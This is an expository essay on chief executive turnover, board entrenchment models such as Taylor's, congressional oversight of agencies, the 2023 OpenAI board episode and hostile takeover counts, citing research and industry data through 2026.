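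*Product Market Competition Shocks, Firm Performance, and CEO Turnover* examines American industries that faced stronger foreign competition after large tariff cuts. Forced turnover rose and became more sensitive to performance. Companies that forced out their chief executives then improved relative to similar companies that kept theirs. This suggests that boards were removing people worth replacing, although a board willing to dismiss its chief executive may also be making other improvements. The results also show that sensitivity can rise without any change in shareholders' rights.

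To replace a chief executive, a board also needs a successor. Cvijanović, Gantchev and Li (2022), in *CEO Succession Roulette*, studied executive transitions at more than 3,000 American companies between 1994 and 2010 and found that only 12.9% of chief executives' departures followed a succession plan that the company had already disclosed. At companies with such plans, turnover was more sensitive to performance, but forced departures were less likely. A researcher who looked only at forced turnover might therefore think these boards weaker than others, even though they would seem stronger when judged by sensitivity to performance.

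Cvijanović and colleagues attribute the higher sensitivity to the board's readiness to replace an underperforming executive. They compared companies with similar observable characteristics, but boards that prepare for succession may also be more independent in ways the data do not measure. If their explanation is right, some boards with full legal power to dismiss a chief executive do not use it because they have not prepared for a replacement.

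## Counts of chief executive turnover since the 1970s

If owners have gained control over managers since the 1970s, boards should now replace chief executives more often, and the extra departures should come mainly at companies that perform badly. Counts of departures go back half a century, so the frequency is fairly easy to check. Fewer researchers have tracked the link between departures and poor performance over the decades, and it has not always risen and fallen with the number of departures.

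Huson, Parrino and Starks (2001), in *Internal Monitoring Mechanisms and CEO Turnover*, found that between 1971 and 1994 boards became more likely to force out chief executives and to hire successors from outside the company. But the relation between performance and forced exits did not change significantly, even though companies had substantially changed their internal governance. Boards apparently became readier to dismiss chief executives in general, without tying dismissals more closely to performance. Forced exits are rare, though, so the study could have missed a modest change in that relation.

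### Board-driven departures and takeovers, 1992–2007

Kaplan and Minton (2006), in *How Has CEO Turnover Changed?*, followed companies from the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies by sales, and included departures that most researchers leave out. They counted a departure when another company bought the firm and the firm's chief executive did not lead the combined business, and when a firm went bankrupt or left the stock exchange. They called these departures external, and those at companies that stayed listed internal, or board-driven. The term "board-driven" overstates the board's role, because the category includes everyone who retired on schedule.

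| Yearly turnover | 1992–1997 | 1998–2005 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 10.3% | 12.8% | 11.8% |
| External | 2.4% | 3.7% | 3.1% |
| Total | 12.7% | 16.5% | 14.9% |

In the version they published in 2012, with data to 2007, total turnover averaged 15.8% a year over the whole period and 16.8% from 2000. At the higher rate, a chief executive lasts about six years on average.

Earlier studies that Kaplan and Minton cite put yearly turnover at about 10% in the 1970s and 1980s and 11.3% in the 1990s. Those studies left out takeovers, which were common in the 1980s, so comparing their figures with 16.8%, which includes takeovers, overstates the increase. The fair comparison is with internal turnover, which was 12.8%, only about three points higher than in the 1980s, and even these two figures come from different lists of large companies.

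The yearly figures also vary widely. Total turnover fell from 25.0% in 2000 to 6.4% in 2003, and shareholders' power over managers cannot plausibly have fallen by three-quarters in that time.

Kaplan and Minton's results on performance are better evidence that boards had changed. They split each company's share return into three parts: its return relative to its industry, the industry's return relative to the stock market, and the market's return. Between 1998 and 2005, a fall of one standard deviation (38 points) in the first part was associated with a rise of 3.5 percentage points in the yearly chance of an internal departure. For a fall of one standard deviation in the industry and market parts, the rises were 2.1 and 2.9 points. All three links were stronger than in 1992–1997, when the market's return had no detectable effect. External departures were not significantly related to any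 of the three parts.

In the 1980s, researchers found that boards replaced managers who lagged behind their industry, while hostile bidders targeted companies in struggling industries. Kaplan and Minton suggest that boards had since taken on the bidders' role as well. The evidence that boards responded to a company's own results is fairly strong, but the evidence that they responded to industry and market returns is weaker. Fee and colleagues found no link between industry returns and overall departures in a broader sample from almost the same years, and the market estimate for 1998–2005 depends on only eight annual returns.

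### Dismissals as a share of departures

Worldwide, forced exits grew much faster than other departures over roughly the same period. Amble (2007), in *Boards flex their muscles as CEO turnover stays high*, reports the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton's count of CEO departures at the world's 2,500 largest public companies. Between 1995 and 2006, yearly turnover rose by 59% and performance-related turnover by 318%. The forced share of departures rose from one in eight to nearly one in three. For every 100 departures in 1995 there were 159 in 2006, and about 40 of the additional 59 were forced. By 2012 overall turnover was about 15%, according to the magazine strategy+business.

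The Conference Board, a business research group, found that the share of American chief executive departures that were dismissals varied widely between 2001 and 2015, with a low of 13.2% in 2005, according to AlbanyCEO's *Exit of Older CEOs from U.S. Companies Slows, The Conference Board Reports* (2016). Yet Kaplan and Minton list 2005 among their years of very high turnover. Unusually many chief executives seem to have left large companies that year, but an unusually small share of those departures were dismissals.

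*Changes in CEO Succession* (Meyer and Murray 2019) reports that 30.5% of departures were forced in 2018, against an average of 24.1%. Scores compiled by exechange put the share at 36.8% for the same year, 41.6% in 2024 and 39.8% in 2025 for companies in the Russell 3000, an index of the 3,000 largest American listed companies. The number of forced exits on this measure rose from 48 in 2017 to 134 in 2024, while all departures rose by only about a quarter. Some of the increase may reflect harder years for the companies rather than a change in how boards behave, because the score depends partly on the share price.

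### The record year of 2025 and the fall in 2026

American companies in the S&P 1500 named 168 new chief executives in 2025, about one for every nine companies and the most since 2010. That figure comes from *2025 S&P 1500 CEO Transitions* (2026), an annual count by the executive-search firm Spencer Stuart. *Shorter Runways, Higher Stakes* (2026), by its competitor Russell Reynolds Associates, found 234 departures across 13 stock indices worldwide, a record and 16% more than in 2024. The Conference Board's *CEO Departures Are Rising, Even at Strong-Performing Companies* (2025) gives rates instead of counts.

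| Publisher | What it counts | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spencer Stuart | New chief executives, S&P 1500 | 157 | 168 |
| Spencer Stuart | New chief executives, S&P 500 | 53 | 59 |
| Russell Reynolds Associates | Departures, S&P 500 | 58 | 59 |
| The Conference Board | Successions, S&P 500 | 10% | 13% (projected) |
| The Conference Board | Successions, Russell 3000 | 11% | 11% |

The three publishers report fairly similar levels of CEO turnover for 2025, but they disagree on whether it rose much and where the changes happened. Spencer Stuart found the sharpest increase among small companies, while the Conference Board found no increase in the Russell 3000, which consists mostly of smaller companies. Russell Reynolds counted half as many departures in technology as the year before (20, down from 40), while Spencer Stuart's count for technology, media and telecommunications nearly doubled,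 from 18 to 33. Both may be right, because Russell Reynolds covers large companies worldwide and Spencer Stuart covers American companies of all sizes.

The year's 59 changes among 500 companies were the most since 2010, but the rate, 11.8%, was the same as the average internal turnover that Kaplan and Minton found for 1992–2005. Turnover was high only compared with the quieter period that followed the financial crisis.

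Russell Reynolds's worldwide totals for the years before 2023 may be too low, because they cover only companies that belonged to each index in March 2023. Companies that had dropped out by then, often after performing poorly, are missing, and they may well have changed chief executives more often than those that remained. Timing also explains some of the increase. Departures from Germany's leading index rose from three to eight, which Russell Reynolds calls partly coincidental because chief executives there serve fixed terms. Korn Ferry's *2025 Global CEO Succession in Large- and Mid-Cap Companies*, a separate worldwide count, puts turnover at 11%.

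Turnover then fell in the first half of 2026. Russell Reynolds's *Global CEO Turnover Index* (O’Kelley and Combe, 2026) recorded 101 departures, down from 118 a year earlier and the fewest for any first half in nine years of tracking. Japan's Nikkei 225 had the largest drop, from 30 to 19, while the S&P 500 went from 36 to 30. The index's first-quarter edition (O’Kelley, Sanderson and Combe, 2026) had shown 22 American departures, up from 21 a year earlier, so the American decline must have come in the second quarter, with about 8 departures compared with 15 a year earlier. No general count for the third quarter seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

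O'Kelley and Combe think rising share prices may have eased the pressure for change. This fits Kaplan and Minton's finding that more chief executives leave when the market falls. If so, owners had less reason to act but were still as able to do so.

The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas linked 17 CEO exits in 2026, through the end of September, to allegations of professional misconduct, compared with 5 in all of 2025 (Ewen, 2026, *CEO exits due to misconduct have doubled compared to 2024*). Boards may have become stricter about misconduct in a year when they replaced fewer chief executives overall, though allegations may also have become more common.

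### A rising rate with a falling sensitivity

In a hypothetical group of 100 companies, 20 are doing badly. In the first year, chief executives leave 6 of the 20 struggling companies (30%) and 4 of the other 80 (5%). In the second year, they leave 5 of the 20 (25%) and 12 of the 80 (15%), perhaps because many chief executives in the larger group have reached retirement age. Overall turnover rises from 10% to 17%, even though one fewer chief executive leaves a struggling company and the gap between the two groups shrinks from 25 percentage points to 10. A rise in the overall rate is therefore not enough to show that owners have tightened their control.

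Chief executives left 18% of the worst-performing quarter of S&P 500 companies in 2024 and 14% in 2025, according to a trade association's summary, OAIMA's *Why CEO Turnover Is Rising in 2025* (2025). Among the other companies, the figure rose from 7% to 12%. For an index of 500 companies, that is about five fewer departures in the worst quarter and 19 more elsewhere. On these figures, all of the net increase came from companies outside the worst quarter.

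The Conference Board calls those companies "strong-performing" in its headline, but they include firms just above the bottom quarter, whose shareholders may have been quite unhappy. It is also unclear how long the change will last. Five fewer departures could easily be chance, and the gap has narrowed before. It shrank from 8.9 points in 2019 to 2.2 in 2020, according to AlbanyCEO's *Stock Performance Losing Influence Whether CEO Stays or Goes* (2021), but had recovered by 2024. The 2025 figures may also change, because they come from filings up to early October. A year earlier, the Conference Board's *CEO Succession Practices in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500* (Tonello, Arnold and colleagues, 2024) projected a rate of 8% for the S&P 500, and the later report put it at 10%.

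Smaller companies did not follow the same pattern. Chief executive turnover in the Russell 3000 was 11% in 2025. It was 18% among the worst-performing quarter of companies, which implies about 9% among the rest. The gap was still about nine points, compared with 11 in 2024.

Over the whole half-century, the number of departures and their link with performance have moved in almost every combination:

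| Period | Departures | Link with performance |
|---|---|---|
| 1971–1994 (Huson and colleagues) | More forced exits | No significant change |
| 1998–2005, against 1992–1997 (Kaplan and Minton) | More | Stronger |
| 2024, Russell 3000 (Tonello and colleagues) | Fewer | Stronger |
| 2025, S&P 500 (The Conference Board) | More | Weaker |

Only the second row is the expected result if owners had gained control and used it against poor managers. The third row is also consistent with that explanation, since boards that replace fewer people but choose them more carefully may be doing their job better.

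### Retirement, age and the demand for leaders who know AI

Many of the extra departures in 2025 may have been retirements that boards had put off. In 2024, Tonello and colleagues found that 40% of chief executives in the Russell 3000 were 60 or older, and that the share with more than 15 years in the job had grown from 11% in 2019 to 18%. Chief executives aged 64 and over had been leaving less often, and the researchers warned of a wave of retirements. Chief executives who left S&P 500 companies in 2025 had served nine years on average, up from seven, as would be expected if that wave had begun.

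Spencer Stuart's figures fit the delayed-retirement explanation less well. Across the S&P 1500, departing chief executives were slightly younger than those who left in 2024, and their average tenure fell from 9.2 to 8.5 years. Even in the S&P 500, 45% of those departing had served five years or less. Delayed retirement probably explains some of the rise in turnover at the largest companies but little of it elsewhere. It could push turnover up again, since more than 11% of S&P 500 chief executives are now between 65 and 69, up from 7% in 2017, according to ESG Dive.

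Spencer Stuart also says that boards and investors lost patience with chief executives who were slow to prepare for AI. This is plausible, but the firm gives no count of departures for this reason, and it earns money by helping boards find successors. *The AI era is turning Corporate America into a CEO churn machine* (Zillman, 2026) describes two quite different cases. Shantanu Narayen announced in March 2026 that he would step down from the software company Adobe. Its shares had fallen 25% since January, partly because investors were impatient with its progress on AI. Doug McMillon had left Walmart earlier in the year, by all accounts voluntarily, and said his successor was the right person to lead the company through the changes AI would bring.

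Both men's exits count as departures, but only Narayen's is evidence that shareholders can remove a manager. The sensitivity of turnover to performance is also an imperfect guide to owner control. A board that replaces a successful chief executive because the company will soon need different skills is using real power over management, but the departure makes turnover look less closely tied to results. Higher turnover at companies that are doing well could therefore come from more active boards as well as from older chief executives, and the published counts do not separate the two.

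## Models of why dismissals are rare

Boards dismiss about 2% of the chief executives of the largest American companies each year. At that rate, an executive has about a 15% chance of being dismissed within eight years. The finance professor Lucian Taylor told Knowledge at Wharton, his business school's magazine, that nobody had a benchmark for judging whether 2% a year was a lot or too little. The rate alone therefore does not show how much control owners have.

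Dismissals may be rare because managers behave well for fear of losing their jobs, or because boards chose good managers and few need replacing. Directors and shareholders may also take years to notice a problem, or may notice it but tolerate it because removing the manager would cost too much. If fear of dismissal makes managers behave well, owners have effective control without using it. If removal costs too much, owners have the legal right to dismiss managers but little effective control. If the managers are good, nobody can tell how much control the owners have, because the owners haven't needed to use it.

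### A threat that nobody carries out

Suppose a company's owners would have to spend $1 million to remove its manager, and the manager knows this. She can divert company money to her own use. If she takes more than $1 million, the owners gain by removing her, so she takes just under $1 million and keeps her job. If removal would cost $1 billion, she takes just under $1 billion and still keeps her job. Whatever removal costs, the owners lose just under that amount and never remove anyone. The removal rate is therefore zero in both cases, although the owners lose a thousand times as much in the second.

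Removals occur once managers are unsure how much their owners would have to pay to remove them. Suppose the owners of 2% of companies can remove a manager for $1 million, the owners of the rest would have to spend $10 million, and managers don't know which kind they work for. Keeping the job is worth another $20 million to the manager. If she takes just under $1 million, she is safe with any owners and gets about $21 million in total. If she takes just under $10 million, she has a 98% chance of getting about $30 million and a 2% chance of getting nothing, for an average of about $29.4 million. Every manager therefore takes just under $10 million, and owners remove the 2% who can be removed for $1 million.

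If the higher cost is $1 billion instead of $10 million, the gamble is even more attractive and owners still remove 2% of managers. But the owners' average loss rises from $9.8 million to about $980 million.

The removal rate can also mislead when owners gain power. In the $10 million version, if more and more owners find a way to remove managers for $1 million, removals at first rise in step, from 2% of managers to 30%. Beyond that point, taking more is no longer worth the risk of removal, so every manager takes just under $1 million and removals fall to zero. Someone who looked only at the removal rate would think the owners had lost control when they had gained it. To tell whether a low rate reflects strong or weak control, researchers need other evidence, such as how managers behave when the threat of a takeover grows or fades. A low rate of overriding AI agents is ambiguous in the same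 way.

### The same dispute about Congress

Political scientists have had a similar argument about whether the United States Congress controls the regulatory agencies it delegates work to. Hearings about an agency's conduct are infrequent, Congress usually gives appointments and budgets only brief attention, and many members know little about what the agencies do. Many critics concluded that the agencies ran themselves. Weingast and Moran, in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982), replied that the same facts would appear if Congress had firm control. Hearings take a lot of time and staff, so Congress would save them for agencies that got out of hand. The better the threat of this "club behind the door" kept agencies in line, the less often Congress would need to use it.

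Weingast and Moran therefore looked at what an agency did. The Federal Trade Commission enforces consumer protection and competition law, and a Senate subcommittee oversees it. They measured the senators' views with ratings from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal campaign group. Between 1964 and 1976, when the subcommittee was more liberal, the commission brought a larger share of its cases under the Truth in Lending Act, a newer consumer law, and a smaller share under the Robinson-Patman Act, an older law that protects small businesses. *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?* (Weingast and Moran, 1983), the academic version, presents this as a test of whether an agency acts independently or Congress controls it.

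Congress did intervene in 1979. Senators criticized the commission in hearings, and over the next two years Congress halted the commission's planned rules on advertising to children and its most controversial investigations. Many observers thought Congress was finally dealing with an agency that had ignored it for years. Weingast and Moran thought the subcommittee had changed more than the agency. Only two of the subcommittee's six members after the 1976 election had served on it the year before. Its average rating fell from 57 to 26 between 1977 and 1979, while that of the whole Senate fell only from 46 to 38. In their view, the commission had been doing what the previous subcommittee wanted and could not change fast enough to suit the new one. If so, Congress intervened because its own wishes had suddenly changed, and it had controlled the commission during the years when it did not intervene.

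McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, explained how Congress could oversee agencies with so little visible effort. It can use "police patrols", inspecting agencies on its own initiative to look for violations. Or it can rely on "fire alarms", procedures that let citizens and interest groups complain, and step in only when they do. Alarms take legislators less effort and direct them to problems that somebody cares about. A researcher who counts only patrols will conclude that Congress is neglecting its job. But alarms help only if the people harmed notice the harm.

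In 1987 the political scientist Terry Moe objected that these theories assumed congressional control and then illustrated how it might work, which showed that control was possible but gave no reason to expect it. He also criticized the studies of the Federal Trade Commission and said this school paid too little attention to other institutions that influence agencies. This is a serious objection to the statistical evidence, because presidents and public enthusiasm for consumer protection could have moved the senators and the commission together. The correlation is still some evidence of control, since an agency with no fear of Congress would have little reason to follow a subcommittee's views.

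Later research has made Congress's apparent passivity less puzzling. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (Selin 2023) found that Congress oversees the executive branch much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. Feinstein's *Congress in the Administrative State* concludes that this oversight significantly affects what agencies do. Congress had seemed passive partly because researchers had counted too few kinds of intervention, much as a list of dismissals leaves out private pressure on a chief executive.

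### How success makes a chief executive harder to remove

A chief executive can also become harder to remove by performing well. *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 1998) models a board that is unsure of its chief executive's ability and revises its estimate as results come in. If the estimate falls far enough below the expected ability of a successor, the board replaces the executive. If it rises above that level, the board has more to lose if the executive leaves, which gives the executive bargaining power. A successful executive can use that power to get less independent directors appointed to board vacancies, and these directors then monitor less closely.

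Suppose a typical successor would earn the company $100 million a year, and after three good years the board thinks its chief executive is worth $140 million. The directors would expect losing him to cost $40 million a year, so they have good reason to give way when he objects to a demanding candidate for the board. If the good years were luck and he is really worth $90 million, the resulting board will take longer to find out than the board that hired him would have.

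In this model, established executives are rarely dismissed both because boards have kept the people who seemed able and because those people have since become harder to remove. Shareholders may not be worse off, because accepting weaker monitoring helps them keep someone they believe to be good. The model also complicates any comparison between independent and friendly boards, since a friendly board may be the result of a chief executive's success. A later survey of the evidence, *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 2003), reports that boards do appear to change with the chief executive's bargaining power. The effect on departures may be modest, however, since Jenter and Lewellen found only a moderate fall in performance-induced turnover over an executive's time in the job.

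### Taylor's estimate of what a dismissal costs

Taylor (2010), in *Why are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, approached the question from the other end by asking how costly a dismissal must seem to directors if they dismiss so few people. In his model, the board goes through the same steps every year:

1. It observes the company's profits relative to its industry, along with other information, such as market share, new projects and how the chief executive spends the working day.
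2. It uses these to revise its estimate of the chief executive's ability, which it can never observe directly.
3. It compares this estimate with what it expects from a new chief executive, whose ability is also uncertain, and makes a change if the expected gain exceeds the cost.

Dismissing a CEO reduces profits because it disrupts the business and the company must pay for severance and the search for a successor. Directors also have personal reasons to avoid a dismissal that shareholders do not share, such as the stress of the change and the loss of an ally or a golfing friend. Taylor calls this reluctance entrenchment. The term also covers the possibility that directors care less about shareholder value than about keeping someone they are comfortable with.

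Taylor collected departures between 1970 and 2006 from the *Forbes* lists of executive pay and used *Wall Street Journal* stories to decide which were dismissals. He then estimated the costs and other unknown quantities in the model by fitting it to the data. If dismissals cost little, boards in the model would dismiss far more than the actual 2% of chief executives a year, so he needed a high cost to match that rate. Some of this cost reduces company profits, and he attributed the rest to entrenchment.

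According to the article's abstract, the average board acts as if replacing the chief executive costs shareholders at least $200 million, and most of that is entrenchment. In the magazine interview, Taylor put the perceived cost at about $1.3 billion, of which only $300 million was a real cost to the company. The two figures are compatible because the $200 million is a minimum, but the interview figure makes the problem look much larger. *How Important are Dismissals in CEO Incentives?* (Remesal 2018) describes Taylor's estimate as 6% of a company's assets, which would be $1.3 billion at a company with about $22 billion in assets.

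Suppose the board of such a company believes that a new chief executive would raise yearly profits by 0.5% of assets, or $110 million. The extra profit would cover the real cost of the change, $300 million, in less than three years, so shareholders would want it. Directors who act as if the change cost $1.3 billion would need the extra profit to last almost 12 years, so they keep the current executive.

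Taylor's model predicts that without entrenchment, boards would dismiss 13% of chief executives a year and shareholder value would rise by 3%. Profitability would rise by only 0.5%, because bad executives would still do some damage before they left and companies would pay the costs of replacement more often. Boards already remove the worst executives, so most of the additional dismissals would be of executives the magazine calls "bad but not horrible".

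A dismissal rate of 13% would exceed the rate at which chief executives left for any reason in Jenter and Lewellen's data, which was 11.7% a year. The prediction also depends on the count of dismissals, which misses chief executives whom boards pushed out quietly. If the true rate is higher than 2%, a smaller cost of dismissal would explain it, and the estimate of entrenchment would fall. The model also treats any cost beyond the effect on profits as entrenchment, so the estimate may include other things that make boards hesitate, such as a shortage of good successors.

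Taylor found that entrenchment was close to zero, and slightly negative, in the larger half of the S&P 500, perhaps because directors of very large companies care more about their public reputations. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Information, Incentives, and CEO Replacement* (2019) quotes him as writing that these boards dismiss more chief executives than is best for shareholders, though that result was not statistically significant. Entrenchment was also lower in 1990–2006 than in the earlier years. Taylor acknowledged in the interview that the directors of a large company could cite his work in their own defense. Their dismissals may be rare because judging ability takes time and replacing an executive is expensive for the company.

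In a summary for a Harvard Law School forum, Taylor explains that real entrenchment harms shareholders once a bad executive is in the job, but that they might rationally agree to some of it in advance. A friendly board may help to attract a talented candidate who would turn down a riskier post. The risk to the candidate is considerable, since earlier studies found that when dismissed chief executives go on to run another company, it is 90% smaller. Taylor's model starts after shareholders have chosen their board, so it cannot show how much protection they should offer.

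### Whether boards learn as the models assume

In the standard learning model, a chief executive's ability never changes, and the board's estimate of it after t years is a weighted average:

m_t = (k × m_0 + x_1 + x_2 + … + x_t) / (k + t)

Here m_0 is the ability of the average candidate, each x is one year's result, and k is how many years of results the board's initial belief counts for. All past years count equally, so each new result makes up a smaller share of the estimate when it arrives than the one before it did. If k is 2, the first year's result makes up a third of the estimate when it arrives, and the tenth year's makes up a twelfth.

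Jenter and Lewellen found neither pattern. Performance over the most recent three or four years affected departures, but older results did not. Boards also stayed nearly as sensitive to new results for at least the first ten years of an executive's tenure.

Suppose an executive beats the industry by 4 points a year for eight years and then trails it by 6 points a year for two. With k at 2 and the average candidate at zero, the formula gives an estimate of +1.7, so the board should keep her. A board that averages only the last three years, which is closer to how real boards behave, gets –2.7 and may well replace her.

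This makes sense if ability changes, though it could also be shortsighted. Jenter and Lewellen define ability broadly, to include how well the executive suits the company, and a good match can turn bad when the company's market or the executive's skills and interests change. Recent results are then the best guide. Guay, Daniel Taylor and Xiao (2014), in *Adapt or Perish*, support this explanation with evidence that chief executives struggle to adapt to shocks in their industry.

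Lucian Taylor's estimate comes from the family of models that Jenter and Lewellen tested, and it is hard to know how much it would change if a CEO's ability could vary over time. A bad match between CEO and firm may improve on its own, which makes a dismissal less valuable and would help explain why boards dismiss so few CEOs. But a good match can also go bad, which gives boards reason to dismiss CEOs they would once have been right to keep.

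Boards also react to information that should hardly matter. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Uninformative Performance Signals and Forced CEO Turnover* (2021) reports that boards were about 1.9 percentage points less likely to dismiss the chief executive when shareholders had made a tiny gain over the year than when they had made a tiny loss, which roughly halved the risk of dismissal. Such a small difference in returns reveals almost nothing about a chief executive's ability. Perhaps a loss of any size attracts complaints that a small gain avoids. Because companies just above and just below zero are so similar, this is strong evidence that something other than careful learning about ability affects dismissals, though it applies only to companies with returns near zero.

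### Newer estimates

Like Jenter and Lewellen, Remesal uses all departures and estimates a separate risk of leaving for reasons unrelated to performance. In the model, investors promise the chief executive future pay, add to it after good results and cut it after bad ones. They turn to dismissal when little promised pay is left to cut. For chief executives appointed between 1993 and 2013, Remesal estimates a dismissal rate of 1.2% a year and a replacement cost of 3.4% of assets, or $64 million at the median company. As a share of assets, this cost is a little over half of Taylor's estimate.

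Jenter and Lewellen's more cautious estimate of performance-induced turnover, 4.4% a year, is almost four times Remesal's dismissal rate. They used share returns, whereas Remesal used cash flows and counted only the departures that investors in the model would order. So estimates that don't rely on press reports can still differ widely, depending on the method used instead.

Remesal's model suggests that the threat of dismissal can strongly influence chief executives even when few are dismissed. At large companies with few independent directors, replacing the chief executive cost about 4% more than at those with many. If that cost fell to match the second group's, the model predicts that the first group could reduce incentive pay by 30%, while its dismissal rate would change relatively little. This prediction assumes that investors write the best possible contracts, and boards that pay too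 much may not cut pay just because they could.

*Reputation, Entrenchment, and Dynamic Managerial Incentives* (Lyman, 2025 draft) adds pay contracts to Taylor's approach and uses data on 42,513 company-years from 1994 to 2019. Boards dismissed 3% of chief executives a year, which Lyman, like Taylor, considers far too few. Removing entrenchment would lower average pay by 9.1%, because boards that can credibly threaten dismissal need less performance pay to motivate executives. The most able fifth of executives gain about $907,000 a year from entrenchment, compared with $45,000 for the least able fifth.

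The boards in Lyman's model learn very slowly. After 15 years, about 40% of their initial uncertainty about an executive remains, which is what the formula above would give if k were 10 and uncertainty meant variance. At the median company, an executive near the top of the ability range brings in $155 million a year more than one near the bottom, so mistakes are expensive. Lyman finds plenty of both slow learning and entrenchment, either of which can keep a poor executive in the job. Having more independent directors would not help much, because boards with few of them face a replacement cost only about 15% higher. But Lyman uses the Parrino procedure to identify dismissals, so the objection that researchers overlook quiet ousters still applies to this estimate.

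### What a dismissal costs the directors

Directors who dismiss a chief executive can harm their own careers as well as lose a friend. Von Meyerinck, Romer and Schmid followed the later careers of directors involved in forced departures. According to Board Agenda's summary, these directors were more likely to stop serving on boards altogether. Those who continued typically lost seats within five years, mostly at the company concerned, and their new seats tended to be at smaller and less prestigious companies. Withheld votes rose by nearly 20% on average and stayed high for three years. The researchers found no sign that a dismissal ever improved a director's reputation.

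The penalty followed only some dismissals, such as those where the board had monitored poorly or reacted late. Shareholders may therefore be punishing directors for letting trouble build up, which is a form of control over the board. But a director who expects to be blamed has a reason to delay the dismissal. Directors who keep a failing chief executive may also lose votes and seats, which would weaken that reason.

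Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Many Companies Aren’t Prepared to Replace Underperforming CEOs* reports that four in ten chief executives still have their jobs after five years of worst-in-class returns on assets. David Larcker, one of the researchers, blames the expense and risk of a search, and personal ties. Slow learning can hardly be the whole explanation after five such years, though some of these boards may have known of good reasons for the poor returns.

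### A removal that did not hold

A board may also dismiss a chief executive and then have to reverse the decision. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was controlled by a nonprofit whose directors had a duty to pursue its mission, not to serve shareholders. On November 17, 2023, they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Within five days OpenAI announced his return, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

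Nobody seriously disputed the OpenAI directors' legal right to dismiss Altman, but they could not keep the company going without him, and he was running it again within a week. A list of dismissals that included private companies would record this as a successful use of the board's power unless its compilers checked whether he had returned.

*Owning What Can Quit* (Cumming, 2026) analyzes a similar problem at academic journals, where a publisher owns the title but the editors and their board can leave. The publisher gains G by replacing the editor. If the board leaves, it takes a share θ of the journal's reputation R to a new journal, and the publisher loses L = θmR, where m is the value to the publisher of each unit of reputation. Leaving costs the board F, the expense of starting again. If both sides know these values and the threat to leave is believable, the publisher backs down before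 anyone resigns when L is at least G. Mass resignations happen when G exceeds L or when the publisher underestimates the board's ability to leave.

At OpenAI, the staff could have taken much of the company's value with them, and Microsoft's offer made it easy to start again. The directors seem to have underestimated this threat when they dismissed Altman, but the reversal came while employees were only threatening to leave. That timing fits Cumming's evidence from 57 mass resignations at journals between 2015 and 2026. Publishers reversed a decision after the resignations in only three cases, all disputes over individual papers, and in none of the 19 cases that involved an editor's replacement.

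## Counts of hostile takeovers

When directors will not dismiss a failing chief executive, an outsider can buy the company and do it. The legal scholar Henry Manne argued in 1965 that a badly run company's shares are cheap because it earns less than it could. Someone who could run it better can buy control at the low price, replace the managers and profit as the shares recover. Manne called this the market for corporate control. Shareholders only have to sell their shares, rather than organize a campaign or win an election. The threat of a takeover also gives managers a reason to keep the share price up, even if nobody bids.

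Takeovers protect shareholders only against fairly serious mismanagement, because a buyer has to offer more than the market price to get control, as Reason's *In Defense of the Corporate Coup* points out. In 2025 the premium on American companies was 48.6%, according to *M&A at a Glance* (2026) by the law firm Paul, Weiss. If a manager keeps a company's value 20% below its potential, the shares would be worth 25% more under a better manager, so a buyer who paid almost 50% more would lose money. Buyers who pay such premiums presumably expect other gains too, such as savings from combining two businesses.

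### Why small shareholders may refuse to sell

*Takeover Bids, the Free-Rider Problem, and the Theory of the Corporation* (Grossman and Hart, 1980) showed that a bidder for a whole company faces a free-rider problem when it tries to buy the shares, even though it would not have to share the later gains once it owned them all.

Suppose a company has a million shares, each owned by a different person. The shares are worth $10 under the present managers and would be worth $15 under better ones. A bidder offers $12 a share, on condition that a majority accepts. Each shareholder knows that one share will not decide the outcome. If the bid fails, every share is still worth $10. If it succeeds, a shareholder who accepted gets $12, while one who refused has a share worth $15. Everyone therefore refuses and the bid fails, although each would have gained $2 if all had accepted. They would sell at $15,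 but at that price the bidder gains nothing from the improvement and loses what it spent on making the bid.

A bidder can get around this in several ways. It can quietly buy 5% of the shares at $10 before announcing the bid, and then gain $5 on each of those 50,000 shares, or $250,000. The bidder profits only if the bid costs less than that, so it is little better off than an activist with the same stake.

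Grossman and Hart analyzed charter provisions that deny part of the gain from a takeover to shareholders who refuse to sell. If the charter lets a successful bidder take $4 a share from them, a share they keep is worth only $11, so the $12 offer succeeds and the bidder makes $3 a share. American law has a similar effect when it lets a buyer with a majority force the remaining shareholders to sell at the offer price, since they gain nothing by refusing. Amihud, Sundaram and Kahan analyzed a solution close to this practice.

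The objection is also weaker when a few large funds own much of the company, because each knows that its refusal could make the bid fail. It still matters when counting bids, because a company can be badly run, cheap and legally open to takeover, yet receive no bid because no bidder could make money from it.

### How researchers decide that a bid is hostile

Researchers usually call a bid hostile if the target's board did not invite it and resisted it in public, so the label depends on what the board let outsiders see. Suppose two companies each receive an offer of $20 a share and eventually sell for $24. The first board bargains in private and announces an agreed merger. The second rejects the $20 offer in a press release and accepts $24 four weeks later. The first takeover counts as friendly and the second as hostile, though both boards may have been trying to get a higher price.

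The economist William Schwert found in *Hostility in Takeovers* (2000) that most deals the press described as hostile were hard to distinguish from friendly ones in economic terms, except that the parties had bargained in public. If hostile bidders mainly went after bad managers, their targets should have looked noticeably worse than other takeover targets. A count of hostile bids therefore partly measures how often the parties argued over price in public.

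### The record from 1965 to 2013

Cain, McKeon and Solomon (2014), in *Do Takeover Laws Matter?*, compiled the longest of these counts from three sources. For 1965–1974, they listed every company that left the stock exchange because of a merger and searched for articles about it in the Wall Street Journal. They used Schwert's data for 1975–1980 and a commercial database of mergers for 1981–2013. They counted a takeover as hostile if the offer was unsolicited and the target resisted for a time. They excluded banks, railroads, airlines and utilities, which left 4,453 mergers.

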